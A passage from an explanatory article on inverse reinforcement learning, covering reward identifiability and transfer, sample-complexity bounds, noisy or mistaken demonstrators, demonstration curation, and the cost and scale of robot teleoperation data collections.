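When the dynamics are fixed, even more rewards fit. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write out the whole set. For a discounted task, their formula amounts to

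R(s, a) = V(s) − γ · (average of V over the next states) − A(s, a),

where V(s) can be any number, and A(s, a) is zero for the expert's action and any non-negative number for the others. In a room with 30 cells and four moves, a reward consists of 120 numbers. The formula leaves 30 values of V and 90 values of A to choose. A complete record of the expert's policy establishes only that none of those 90 is negative.

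An expert who chooses at random in a known way reveals more. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the expert maximises reward plus λ times the randomness of its policy, which makes better actions exponentially more likely. The feasible rewards are then

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ · (average of V over the next states).

The frequencies π(a|s) take the place of the 90 unknown penalties, but the 30 values of V remain free even if the learner has seen enough demonstrations to know the policy exactly. Setting all 30 to zero gives R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s), a reward that only restates how often the expert takes each action. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly but contains no separate information about wet floors or the far side of the room.

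### Why a reward that fits can fail elsewhere

Many methods learn a reward that depends on the state and action but not on where the action leads. Suppose the learner has recovered the reward for the strip by the window as 5 points for trying to step in and −5 for stepping out. This reward leads to perfect crossings until someone puts a glass door across the edge of the strip. The robot then does best by walking into the door forever, because each attempt earns it 5 points, minus 1 for the step, and leaves it where it was.

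*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the standard models of expert behaviour cannot guarantee that a learned reward will transfer to arbitrary new dynamics or discount factors. Changing only the starting state is harmless, but this assumes that the learner knows what the expert would do in every state, including states the expert never visits from its usual start.

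*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, for a wide class of models, even a very small change in the dynamics is enough that some of the rewards that fit the old behaviour are as far apart in the new environment as the paper's distance measure allows.

How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the spurious bonuses. Suppose the glass door is usually open and blocks the robot on only 1% of attempts. With bonuses of 5 points, each trip into the strip and out again gains about 0.05 points from the blocked attempts, too little to make up for the roughly two steps it takes, so the robot doesn't make the trip. With bonuses of 1,000 points, each trip gains about 10 points, and the robot never finishes crossing. Both reward functions fit the original demonstrations equally well. For small changes in dynamics, *Towards the Transferability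 of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which a reward learned from a single expert does transfer.

### Watching experts in two environments

A second environment can remove nearly all of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues consider two experts with the same reward but different dynamics or discount factors. Each expert's policy gives a formula for the reward with its own unknown values, V₁ or V₂. Because the reward is the same, the two formulas must agree for every state and action:

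λ log π₁ + V₁ − γ₁ · (average of V₁) = λ log π₂ + V₂ − γ₂ · (average of V₂).

In the 30-cell room, this gives 120 equations for 60 unknowns. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which behavior is best in a discounted task that never ends.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for what counts as differing enough. The test puts the coefficients of the equations into a matrix and computes its rank, the number of independent equations. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2S − 1, where S is the number of states. For the room, the required rank is 59.

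The condition held in all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions. It also held on a 100-cell grid where each move had a chance of going to a random neighbouring cell, 40% in one environment and 20% in the other, and when only the discount factor differed between environments. These tests used the experts' exact policies, so they show what ideal data would reveal.

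Finding suitable experts may be harder than checking the rank. Rolland and colleagues suggest that a single expert could be enough if the environment, such as a financial market, changes over time while the reward stays the same. A known deadline can also replace the second environment. Cao and colleagues prove that the way an expert's choices change as the deadline approaches can determine the reward up to a constant, provided the reward at the deadline is known and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied states.

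Rolland and colleagues show that demonstrations from any number of experts cannot fully identify the reward if the state includes something the agent cannot influence, such as the weather. A bonus for sunny days adds the same amount to every policy, so it never affects a choice. Such a reward matters only if an agent gains influence over the variable. For instance, a shop's preference for high customer demand could stay invisible until the shop starts to advertise.

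Two environments can pass the rank test even if they are almost identical. Many of the equations then nearly repeat one another, so a small error in the estimated policies causes a large error in the reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that passing the test does not guarantee transfer when the learner has only demonstrations. The paper replaces the test with a graded measure, the principal angles between the two sets of dynamics, and proves that a reward learned from two sufficiently different environments transfers to any dynamics.

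The number of demonstrations matters again here, because more demonstrations give a better estimate of the expert's policy when that policy is random. As a rough guide, if the environments are so alike that errors double, the learner needs four times as many demonstrations. Choosing more distinct environments can therefore reduce the number needed. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learner free to choose any dynamics needs only a logarithmic number of experiments. Villin and colleagues select from the dynamics available.

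### What the reward-recovery bounds count

Several papers give a "sample complexity of inverse reinforcement learning", but most of these figures are not numbers of demonstrations.

Komanduru and Honorio's 2019 result is that, for n states and k actions, a number of samples of the order of

(n²/β²) · log(nk)

is enough to find a reward that makes the expert's policy optimal. Here β is the margin by which the expert's action beats the alternatives. But the learner already has the expert's complete policy. It uses the samples to estimate the dynamics, meaning where each action leads from each state. In the wet room, where the learner has the map, it would need no samples at all, and w would still be uncertain.

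The margin matters because a small error in the learner's estimate of the dynamics can reverse its conclusion. Suppose one button opens the door to a red room 51% of the time and a blue room 49% of the time, while another opens each with equal probability. An expert who always presses the first button prefers the red room, but a learner that estimates the 51% as 49% will conclude that the expert prefers the blue one. More demonstrations will correct this mistake only if the learner also records which door opens.

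Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that some problems need at least on the order of n log n samples. In the problems they construct, the expert always takes the first of two actions, which leads to every state with equal probability. The problems differ only in where the second action leads, so recordings of the expert look the same in all of them. Even with unlimited recordings, the learner could not tell which problem it faced. It would need samples of the second action, which the expert never takes.

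Metelli and colleagues obtained a lower bound for a more demanding goal, estimating the whole feasible reward set. With H steps per run, S states, A actions, accuracy ε and failure probability δ, the number of samples in the worst case is at least of the order of

(H³SA/ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S).

If the dynamics are the same at every step, H³ becomes H². The formula for this case gives at least 73,000 samples for 30 states, four actions, 20 steps, rewards between −1 and 1, an accuracy of 0.1 and a 3% chance of failure.

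Each of these is a query to the environment. The learner picks a state and an action and observes the next state, as if someone could place the robot in any cell and try any move. The main theorem again assumes that the expert's policy is known. An appendix drops that assumption and lets a query also return the expert's action in the chosen state. Such a query still covers only one state, while a demonstration records a whole run but covers only the states on the expert's path.

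The 73,000 queries don't single out a reward either. They ensure that every reward in the true feasible set is within ε of some reward in the estimated set, and vice versa. A learner that succeeds has an accurate estimate of the feasible set, but the set itself is no smaller than before.

If the environment's dynamics are known and an optimal expert always takes the same action in a given state, one recorded action per state determines the entire feasible set of reward functions, and further recordings of the same states add nothing. Guarantees that account for the amount of expert data have begun to appear. Villin and colleagues, for example, give one for transfer to any dynamics, with a rate that does not depend on how many environments are available.

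### Whether the true reward is needed

A reward can be useful without being the true one. In the wet room, every penalty between 1.5 and 3 leads to the right route in layouts A and B and in the layout with a 14-step dry route. A better estimate of w would not improve the choices of a robot that works only in those three layouts.

Rolland and colleagues showed that rewards learned in two environments are guaranteed to produce an optimal policy in a third exactly when watching an expert in the third would not narrow the set of possible rewards any further. They tested this condition in a grid with wind, which the agent cannot influence, so the reward was not identifiable. The reward learned from four experts under different wind patterns still produced the optimal policy under a new pattern.

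They found the same in a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states. The rank was 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward, but the learner could still predict the firm's behaviour when shocks to productivity became much more variable. When they told the learner that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, it recovered the reward exactly.

Other uses require predictions about conditions that nobody has observed. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been among the highest in the world and have varied little. Economists who wanted to predict the effect of a lower tax had to infer what buyers valued from choices made under the high one. If two rewards explain those choices equally well but predict different responses to a tax cut, the policy advice depends on which reward the economists use.

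When no further data are available, the learner still has to act on some reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares three approaches. Many methods take any reward that fits the demonstrations, which works well if that reward happens to be close to the true one. Another approach minimises the largest possible loss over all the rewards that fit, but this can be overly conservative and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli instead minimise the average loss over a bounded subset of these rewards.

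A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average value over many candidate rewards equals its value under the average reward, or centroid. The learner can compute the centroid and plan as if it were the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli derive a formula for the centroid and show how to estimate it from recorded demonstrations alone.

Averaging requires deciding how much weight each reward gets, and equal weights can favour some policies over others. If w is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, an expert in layout A has an 85% chance of taking the dry route before anyone has watched a crossing. Lazzati and Metelli show that a common choice, equal weight for all rewards between −1 and 1, also favours some policies. They choose weights that treat all policies alike. This removes the bias but is still an assumption, since people crossing rooms do not pick their policies at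 random.

A third layout of the wet room has the same short route and a dry route of 8 steps. If all penalties between 1.5 and 3 are weighted equally, their average (the centroid) is 2.25. The short route is then equivalent to 8.5 steps, so the robot takes the dry route. If w is really 1.5, the short route is equivalent to only 7 steps, and the robot loses 1 point. A method that returns any reward that fits could choose 1.5 and send the robot along the short route, losing 2 points if w is really 3. The centroid gives a smaller average loss, 0.17 points against 0.67, but it does not reveal which route the expert would take, whereas a single crossing by the expert in the new layout would.

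## What makes a demonstration good enough

Even a crossing in the right layout tells the learner something about w only if the expert's choice depends on w in a way the learner understands. People who say that IRL needs high-quality demonstrations usually mean near-optimal ones, but demonstrations can fall short in other ways too. In the wet room:

- The expert may be clumsy, preferring the dry route but sometimes taking a wrong turn into the water.
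- Two experts may both be skilled but have different habits, because one minds wet shoes and the other doesn't.
- The expert may make the same mistake every time, for example by believing that the dry route is longer than it is.
- The expert may see something that the recording leaves out, such as a cable across the dry route.
- The recording may stop halfway, so that the learner can't tell where the expert was going.

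More demonstrations help a great deal if the expert is merely clumsy. They do much less about the other problems.

### Clumsy experts

IRL methods that allow for mistakes often assume a noisily rational expert, also known as a Boltzmann-rational one. The probability that this expert takes action a in state s is

π(a|s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′, and Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking a and acting optimally afterwards. The parameter β measures how reliably the expert picks better actions. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the expert approaches perfection. Costly mistakes are much rarer than cheap ones. With β = 1, an action one point worse than the best is 37% as likely as the best, and an action five points worse is less than 1% as likely.

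Rawat and Rust derive the same formula for an expert who makes no mistakes. In the economic version of the model, each action carries a small random bonus that the expert sees and the observer doesn't, and the expert takes the action with the highest total value, including the bonus. If the bonuses follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution and change independently at every step, the choices look noisily rational to the observer. The formula therefore covers both mistakes and reasons the observer can't see, as long as those reasons don't persist from one step to the next.

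The unreliable expert who stayed dry in 73% of crossings in layout A was noisily rational, with β = 1/λ. For whole routes, the model gives

P(dry route in A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2w − 3))),

where 2w − 3 is the extra cost of the short route. With β = 1 and w = 2, the other 27% of crossings are slips. A learner that assumed a perfect expert could explain this mixture only by concluding that the routes cost exactly the same, so that w = 1.5. One slip in a thousand crossings would be enough to force that conclusion.

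A learner that allows for noise uses the frequency of dry crossings instead. To estimate that frequency to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, it needs about

1.96² × 0.73 × 0.27 / 0.05² ≈ 300 demonstrations.

If the learner knows that β = 1, this puts w between about 1.9 and 2.1. Estimating this one number takes many crossings, but a perfect expert would have revealed only that w is at least 1.5.

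If the learner doesn't know β, it can't separate skill from preference using the 300 demonstrations, because a less careful expert who minds the water more (β = 0.5 and w = 2.5) produces the same 73%. In layout B, the careful expert takes the dry route in 12% of crossings and the less careful one in 38%, so about 30 crossings there would usually be enough to tell them apart. With crossings from both layouts, the learner can solve for both β and w, because the log-odds of the dry route are β(2w − 3) in A and β(2w − 6) in B, which differ by 3β whatever w is.

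A learner can still pick up the expert's mistakes if it copies behaviour too closely. Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022) point out in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that maximum entropy IRL matches the expert's feature counts. The expert with β = 1 and w = 2 steps in 0.54 wet cells per crossing on average, so a learner that matches this figure also gets wet in 27% of its crossings. Its average cost is 7.27, when 7 was possible. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm likewise copies an expert's flaws along with the skill. The learner can do better by planning for the inferred reward instead of reproducing the behaviour, which with w = 2 would mean always taking the dry route.

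Pooling demonstrations from different people can mislead even a learner that allows for noise. Suppose one expert has w = 1 and another has w = 4, both choose perfectly, and they cross equally often in each layout. The expert who hardly minds water always takes the short route, and the other always takes the dry one. Half the pooled crossings are then dry in both A and B. A single noisily rational expert could produce this only with β = 0, so the learner would infer that one person made all the crossings and chose at random. If the recordings showed who made each crossing, the learner could fit a separate w for each person.

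### Mistakes that do not average out

A demonstrator's mistaken belief can bias every demonstration in the same direction. *Data for IRL*, a forum post about learning human values, gives the example of a person who takes a long route because they don't know about a shortcut. A learner that assumes the person knew about it may conclude that they wanted something along the long route. Risk aversion can cause a similar error. If a risk-averse person turns down a gamble with a better average payoff, a learner that doesn't account for their risk aversion will overestimate how much they value the safe option.

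Suppose that the wet-room expert has β = 1 and w = 2 but believes that the dry route in layout A has 9 steps, when it has 7. The expert expects to lose 8 points on the short route and 9 on the dry route, and so takes the dry route in only 27% of crossings. A learner that assumes the expert knows the map infers that w = 1, and another thousand demonstrations will only make it more certain. A robot that plans for w = 1 always takes the short route and loses one point per crossing compared with the dry route. This is worse than the expert, who loses only 0.73 points on average because the expert's slips sometimes lead to the better route.

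Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, compared the two sorts of fault in a simulated task in which an arm picks up an object and carries it to a goal. A scripted controller supplied clean demonstrations, and Bedi damaged 40% of them. In one data set, the damage was shaky movements, tremor, detours and runs that ended early. In the other, the gripper opened while the arm was carrying the object, which fell short of the goal. Bedi then trained cloned policies on 150 demonstrations at a time.

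The policies succeeded in 55% of test runs with the first damaged set, against 72% with clean demonstrations only. With the dropped-object set, they succeeded in 36%, against 63%. Bedi's explanation is that cloning averages over demonstrations, so wobbles largely cancel out, but a wrong action that always occurs in the same part of the task does not. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly, because every policy was trained on the same number of demonstrations. Each condition also had only three training runs, and the nine-point difference between the two clean scores gives an idea of how noisy the comparison is.

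Many IRL methods treat human error as purely random. Xu, Gao and Hsu, for example, model it as Gaussian noise added to the intended action, though they acknowledge that real errors have more structure because people plan imperfectly and have limited information.

### How wrong the model of the expert can be

A learner's model of the expert is misspecified if it is wrong about how preferences lead to behaviour. Some misspecification is unavoidable with people, so a learner has to tolerate some of it. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows how much it can tolerate under the standard models, assuming unlimited data.

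A learner that assumes a noisily rational expert is much more robust to misspecification than one that assumes a perfect expert, which tolerates none. If the learner needs only a reward whose best policy is right in the demonstrated environment, the expert doesn't have to follow the noisily rational formula and only has to take the best action more often than any other in every state. If the learner needs to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones, the expert must follow the formula, but the learner can still be wrong about β.

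A wrong β is harmless in that result because it only multiplies the whole reward by a positive factor. In the wet room, the learner already knows that each step reduces the reward by 1, so it can't rescale the whole reward, and a wrong β makes its estimate of w wrong instead. Changing w from 2 to 2.5 doesn't change the best route in layout A or layout B. The error matters in a layout with an 8-step dry route, where the two routes are equally good at w = 2 but the dry one is better at w = 2.5.

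Errors about the environment are more dangerous. The standard models can't guarantee the right best policy if the learner had the wrong dynamics or discount factor, just as they can't guarantee that a reward will transfer to new ones. The 2022 paper suggested that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably give a nearly correct result. A sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), showed that this isn't guaranteed. It measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rewards rank all policies identically. However small the error in the discount factor or the dynamics, the learned reward can be about 0.5 away from the true one, which the paper describes as nearly orthogonal.

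A small error can do this, as the strip of floor by the window shows. A learner that ignores discounting may include a bonus of 1,000 points for stepping onto the strip and an equal penalty for stepping off. The penalty comes one step later, so a discount factor of 0.99 shrinks it to 990, and each trip gains about 10 points. As with the glass door, a robot that plans with this reward never finishes crossing.

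Skalse and Abate also proved that experts with opposite preferences can behave almost identically. For example, one expert might take the dry route in 51% of crossings and another in 49%. If both choose carefully, they are nearly indifferent between the routes, and confusing one expert with the other does little harm. But if both are very clumsy, they may care a great deal about the water, and a small error in the estimated frequency could lead the learner to choose the wrong route.

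These are worst cases over a very wide range of rewards. As Skalse and Abate note, restricting the possible rewards may restore some guarantees, provided the true reward is still among them. For example, a learner whose rewards can depend only on steps and wet cells can't assign bonuses to the strip by the window.

Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that a single data set of demonstrations isn't enough to learn both the reward and the expert's faults, even with a preference for simple explanations. The learner in the wet room could estimate β and w together only because it already knew what form the expert's errors took.

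### When the expert sees more than the recording shows

Good decisions can look like mistakes if the recording leaves out the reason for them. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine doctors who give Treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B to everyone else. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure, but the data set doesn't include blood pressure. Conventional IRL may infer that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were wrong. A system that planned for the resulting reward would give B to everyone, which is the wrong treatment for patients with low blood pressure.

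The noisily rational formula can match the 75% and 25% frequencies, but it treats each decision as independent. A patient with low blood pressure now may well still have it an hour later, so the apparent mistakes come in runs.

Benac and colleagues developed a method to estimate how much information would have to be missing for the experts to have been right. It first fits one reward to all the recorded runs, then freezes this reward and gives each run its own adjustment, with a penalty that keeps the adjustments small. The estimate is the size of the adjustments that remain.

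In a simulated navigation test of the method, the expert turned left or right at a fork depending on a signal that the learner couldn't see. Conventional IRL matched 68% of the expert's actions near the fork, and the method's adjustments raised this to 99.6%. The average adjustment was 1.2 with one signal at one fork, 1.1 when one signal controlled two forks, and 2.7 when each of the two forks had its own signal. The size of the adjustment therefore depended on the amount of hidden information rather than the number of decisions.

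They also used intensive-care records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure, with 14 clinical measurements and four treatment options. Conventional IRL matched 63% of the clinicians' actions, and the adjustments raised this to 89%. With only the time as input, the match rose from 55% to 90%, and the adjustments had to be more than twice as large.

The increase to 89% is not evidence that the clinicians were right, because the method assumes they were nearly optimal. An adjustment for each patient can account for a doctor's habits or errors as easily as for a missing measurement. Telling these explanations apart requires outside knowledge, such as what the staff could observe at the bedside.

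Even when the expert uses only information that was available to the learner, the recording may omit information needed to explain the expert's behavior. *Data for IRL* describes an agent that fetches a key from one corner of a room and uses it to open a chest in another. If the recorded states don't show whether the agent has the key, the detour seems pointless, and maximum entropy IRL assigns reward to places along the way. Recordings that are too short cause a similar problem. In another of the post's examples, a recording of part of a journey is consistent with a reward in any of six places.

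### Experiments with human operators

The best-known controlled experiment on the quality of human demonstrations comes from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021). It trained cloned policies, so its results are about matching performance rather than recovering a reward. Six people steered simulated robot arms remotely. Two were experienced, two were adequate and two were inexperienced, and each recorded 50 demonstrations of every task. A single experienced operator also recorded 200 demonstrations per task.

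In the Square task, the arm has to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. The table shows how often the trained policies succeeded. Policies "with memory" use recent observations as well as the current one.

| Demonstrations | Cloning | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from inexperienced operators | 22% | 39% |
| 100 from adequate operators | 27% | 45% |
| 100 from experienced operators | 59% | 66% |
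| 200 from inexperienced and experienced operators | 47% | 73% |
| 200 from adequate and experienced operators | 57% | 74% |
| 300 from all six | 53% | 78% |
| 200 from the single experienced operator | 79% | 84% |

Skill clearly mattered, since 200 demonstrations from the single operator gave better results than 300 from the mixed group, whether or not the policy had memory. But poor demonstrations harmed only some learners. Adding 100 demonstrations from inexperienced operators to 100 from experienced ones lowered the success rate of plain cloning from 59% to 47%, but raised that of cloning with memory from 66% to 73%. In an easier task, placing a can in a bin, memory almost removed the difference between operators. Policies with memory succeeded in 92% of runs when trained on demonstrations from inexperienced operators and 99% when trained on those from experienced ones, compared with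 57% and 83% for policies without memory.

Memory may help because people act on more than what they currently see. A policy that uses earlier steps has some chance of inferring which strategy the operator was following. If so, part of the quality problem is missing information, which a better learner can partly make up for without better demonstrations.

Consistency probably explains some of the single operator's advantage. On the Square task, a policy with memory reached 84% with 200 demonstrations from that operator and 74% with 200 from four adequate and experienced operators. One person has one set of habits as well as one level of skill, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Other evidence suggests that differences in habit matter. When Mandlekar and colleagues made the policy predict a single action instead of a range of possible ones, results on the mixed group's demonstrations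 got worse, with a relative drop of 58% in a two-armed task. If one operator passes an object on the left and another on the right, the average of their actions may lead into the object.

In a further test, one operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one successful and one in which the operator deliberately threw the can outside the bin. Cloning with memory, trained on both sets, succeeded in 70% of runs, compared with 99% when trained on 100 successful demonstrations from experienced operators. All these figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers tested many saved versions of each policy and reported the best.

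Researchers still use the six operators' recordings as a benchmark, for instance in *RoMAN-Flow (2026)*. The recordings have also become a standard test for curation, the selection of demonstrations worth training on. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) judge a demonstration by its effect on the trained policy. They train a policy, run it and note which runs succeed. For each demonstration, they then estimate whether giving it slightly more weight in training would make the actions from successful runs more likely and those from failed runs less likely.

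Policies trained on less than a third of the data, selected in this way, matched the state of the art on the benchmark. Every candidate demonstration had completed its task, so completing the task doesn't guarantee that a demonstration is useful. General measures of quality sometimes gave worse results than choosing demonstrations at random.

The drawback is that the robot has to run an imperfect policy many times before anyone knows which demonstrations to keep. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) avoids this by scoring only the path of the robot's hand. Untrained users tend to hesitate, overshoot and correct themselves, and the score is meant to detect these jerky movements. When the score was used to discard half of the can demonstrations, the rest had an average operator grade of 2.53 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared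 with 1.99 for random selection and 2.67 for perfect selection.

The score is less clearly a measure of smoothness. As defined, it adds up the power of the movement at all frequencies. By Parseval's theorem, this total depends on how long the demonstration lasts and which positions the hand visits. The score may work largely because less skilled operators take longer, as Mandlekar and colleagues observed in the same recordings.

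Scores based on movement can also miss the most harmful faults. In Bedi's experiment, a smoothness score tended to rate demonstrations with dropped objects above clean ones, though a person watching the recordings would have noticed the drops immediately. Selecting by that score gave a success rate of 27%, compared with 36% without selection, but this difference could be due to chance. The best of the seven scores, which compared the states in each demonstration with those in similar demonstrations, raised success to only 48%.

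Sojib and colleagues also tested their method with the kind of demonstrator a household robot would have. Five older adults at a retirement facility, four aged 79 to 86 and one of undisclosed age, taught a robot arm to open a microwave. After practicing with the controls for half an hour, each recorded 15 to 20 demonstrations, stopping when they felt tired or uncomfortable. Training on the selected demonstrations gave a higher success rate than training on all of them. But discarding demonstrations is a significant loss of data when each person can provide only 20.

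## What demonstrations cost and where they run out

The older adults who taught a robot to open a microwave each recorded 15 to 20 demonstrations before they stopped. A practised professional can record that many in about half an hour, so tiredness rarely limits a company. The company pays mainly for getting varied demonstrations, but also for equipment, failed recordings and labelling. Drivers and doctors leave records of their decisions anyway, so their demonstrations are cheap to collect, but nobody can choose what those records contain.

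### The price of 500 demonstrations

Silicon Valley Robotics Center's *How Much Does Robot Data Collection Cost in 2026?* gives an itemised estimate for 500 demonstrations of one pick-and-place task, in which an arm picks up an object and puts it down somewhere else. The operator uses teleoperation, steering the robot by remote control while its sensors and commands are logged. An organisation doing the work itself would pay roughly:

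| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Low-cost arm, controls, cameras and computer | $8,000 |
| Operator's time (20 hours of a graduate student) | $2,000–4,000 |
| Software set-up and quality checks | $5,000–10,000 |
| Storage and computing | $500 |

The estimated total is $15,500 to $22,500, or $31 to $45 per demonstration. The publisher sells data collection for $8,000 to $15,000 for a project like this, so it has a reason to make the alternative look expensive. The estimate also values the student's time at $100 to $200 an hour, although a trained operator costs $25 to $50.

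Once the equipment and software are in place, each additional demonstration costs between $2 and $4.50. At $40 an hour and 40 demonstrations an hour, each recording costs $1. Quality checks reject 20% to 30% of recordings, which raises the cost of each usable one to about $1.30, and a senior engineer's supervision brings it to around $2. Marking where each run starts and ends, and converting the files, adds between 50 cents and $1. Some models also need a written description of the task, which can add another dollar.

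A method that needed 250 demonstrations instead of 500 would therefore save only about 5% of this budget. For a short task in one place, the number of demonstrations has little effect on the total cost. It matters much more when each demonstration is long, needs a scarce specialist or takes place somewhere new.

New operators also need 4 to 8 hours of practice before their recordings are usable, and 20 to 40 hours before the recordings are consistently good, according to the same guide. Recording 500 demonstrations at 40 an hour takes 12.5 hours, so training an operator can take longer than recording the demonstrations.

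Operators spend most of each hour on something other than demonstrating. At 40 demonstrations an hour, each one takes 90 seconds of the operator's time. In Cowling's ball-and-basket task, the movement itself averaged 17 seconds, and putting the balls back after a test run took about 20. Balls are easy to put back, but a robot learning to fold boxes or pour coffee needs a fresh box or an empty cup each time.

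Rejection rates can be far higher than the guide's 20% to 30%. At a state-funded centre in Wuhan, 70 trainers work eight-hour shifts with 46 humanoid robots and produce about 100 usable hours of data a day, according to Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026). That is one usable hour for every 5.6 hours of trainers' work, excluding the work of employees who label every few seconds of video with phrases such as "extend arm". Hindustan Times' *China will struggle to make money from humanoid robots* describes a coffee-making station at what appears to be the same centre, where eight hours of pouring yield three useful hours. Most of the rest contains errors that the engineers don't want the robots to learn.

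The cost of covering new situations is the hardest to estimate. The Wuhan centre spent 200 million yuan ($29 million) on a 12,000-square-metre building with imitation kitchens and bedrooms. A smaller project, *FastUMI‑100K* (2025), used five standardised environments for 54 household tasks. Neither is much like visiting thousands of real homes. The Silicon Valley company advises customers to budget two to three times their first estimate for data collection, and to expect at least one more round of recording after they train the first policy and see which situations are missing.

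### The largest robot collections

Research collections have grown from demonstrations in a single office kitchen to thousands of hours of two-armed work. Tech Times gives the figures for the two oldest collections in the table. Those for AgiBot-World and ABC-130K come from *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* by Allshire, Singh and colleagues, who released ABC-130K in June 2026.

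| Collection | Size | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (2022) | 130,000 demonstrations, over 700 tasks | Google ran 13 robots for 17 months |
| Open X-Embodiment | About 1 million demonstrations, 22 types of robot | Research labs pooled 60 data sets |
| AgiBot-World | 3,000 hours | Two-armed robots at $30,000 each |
| FastUMI-100K | 600 hours, 54 tasks | 10 collectors and 3 support staff |
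| ABC-130K | 3,553 hours, 134,806 demonstrations, 195 tasks | Operators steered inexpensive two-armed robots |

ABC-130K is the largest open collection of teleoperated demonstrations. Its download page, XDOF's *ABC-130k*, lists slightly different totals of 130,703 demonstrations and 3,591 hours.

The RT-1 figures work out to about 20 demonstrations per robot per day. By the vendor's estimate, a practised operator could record that many in half an hour, so a long campaign runs much more slowly than an hourly rate suggests. According to OhmyNews' *100만시간 로봇 학습 데이터 시작한다*, a newer centre in Sichuan with 150 humanoid robots gathered 1.5 million recordings in half a year, which is about 55 per robot per day.

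These totals are large mainly because the collections cover many tasks. ABC-130K averages about 690 demonstrations per task, though the hours per task vary enormously. That average falls within the 300 to 1,200 that the Silicon Valley company thinks most manipulation tasks need for a policy to handle 80% of the variations it was trained for. Far fewer can be useful for one narrow task. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot learned to hammer a nail. Training took 50 hours with a carefully designed reward and no demonstrations. With 25 human demonstrations, it took about six hours, and the robot learned a better technique.

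More hours of demonstrations don't guarantee success on any particular task. Before the public data set was final, Allshire and colleagues trained six versions of their policy on 7,000 hours of internal recordings. The best version put plastic bottles in a bin in 73.5% of test runs. On a task that required turning mugs the right way up, no version fully succeeded in more than 2% of runs.

Combining other people's recordings is cheaper than collecting new ones, but it creates quality problems. Allshire and colleagues find Open X-Embodiment hard to use because its quality varies widely and its task and action descriptions are unreliable. Two earlier collections, DROID and BridgeData V2, are high quality, but each uses only one type of arm and consists mostly of one-step pick-and-place tasks.

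### What an hour of teleoperation costs

*State of Robotics 2026* (2026) reports that the price of teleoperation fell by about two thirds in two years, from $340 an hour in early 2024 to $195 in early 2025 and $118 in March 2026. It attributes the fall to control devices costing under $2,000, partly automated labelling and common file formats. The figures are widely repeated, and Tech Times cites the first and last as evidence that data is getting cheaper. The report comes from Silicon Valley Robotics Center, which also produced the itemised estimate. It bases the figures on the company's own research and operators' advertised prices, and gives little detail on method.

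The company's figures are hard to reconcile. At 40 demonstrations an hour and $118 an hour, 500 demonstrations would cost about $1,500, or $3 each. Its guide lists the same job at $8,000 to $15,000, or $16 to $30 each. The annual report lists a need for 300 to 1,200 demonstrations and a budget of $50,000 to $150,000, which is well over $100 each. The higher figures presumably include set-up, supervision and repeated rounds of recording, so the hourly price is a poor basis for estimating what a working policy will cost.

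Chinese prices are in a similar range. HSBC analyst Corey Chan puts the cost of training-centre data at 500 to 700 yuan ($75 to $105) an hour, Hindustan Times reports. If that is the price of an hour of operation and only three hours in eight are useful, each useful hour costs $200 to $280. OhmyNews cites a July 2026 Chinese industry report that puts the cost of delicate tasks at about 500 yuan an hour, plus 300,000 to 400,000 yuan for each teleoperation rig.

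These prices may not cover the costs. insidecm's *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* estimates from disclosures by the robot maker AgiBot that labour alone costs 265 to 2,244 yuan per hour of recorded movement, while such data sells for 500 to 1,000 yuan. At the collectors' wage of 21 to 26 yuan an hour, that is roughly 10 to 100 hours of paid work per recorded hour. About four fifths of China's training centres have state backing, so they can keep selling at a loss. A buyer elsewhere can't assume that the Chinese price reflects the cost of collection.

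### The trade in first-person video

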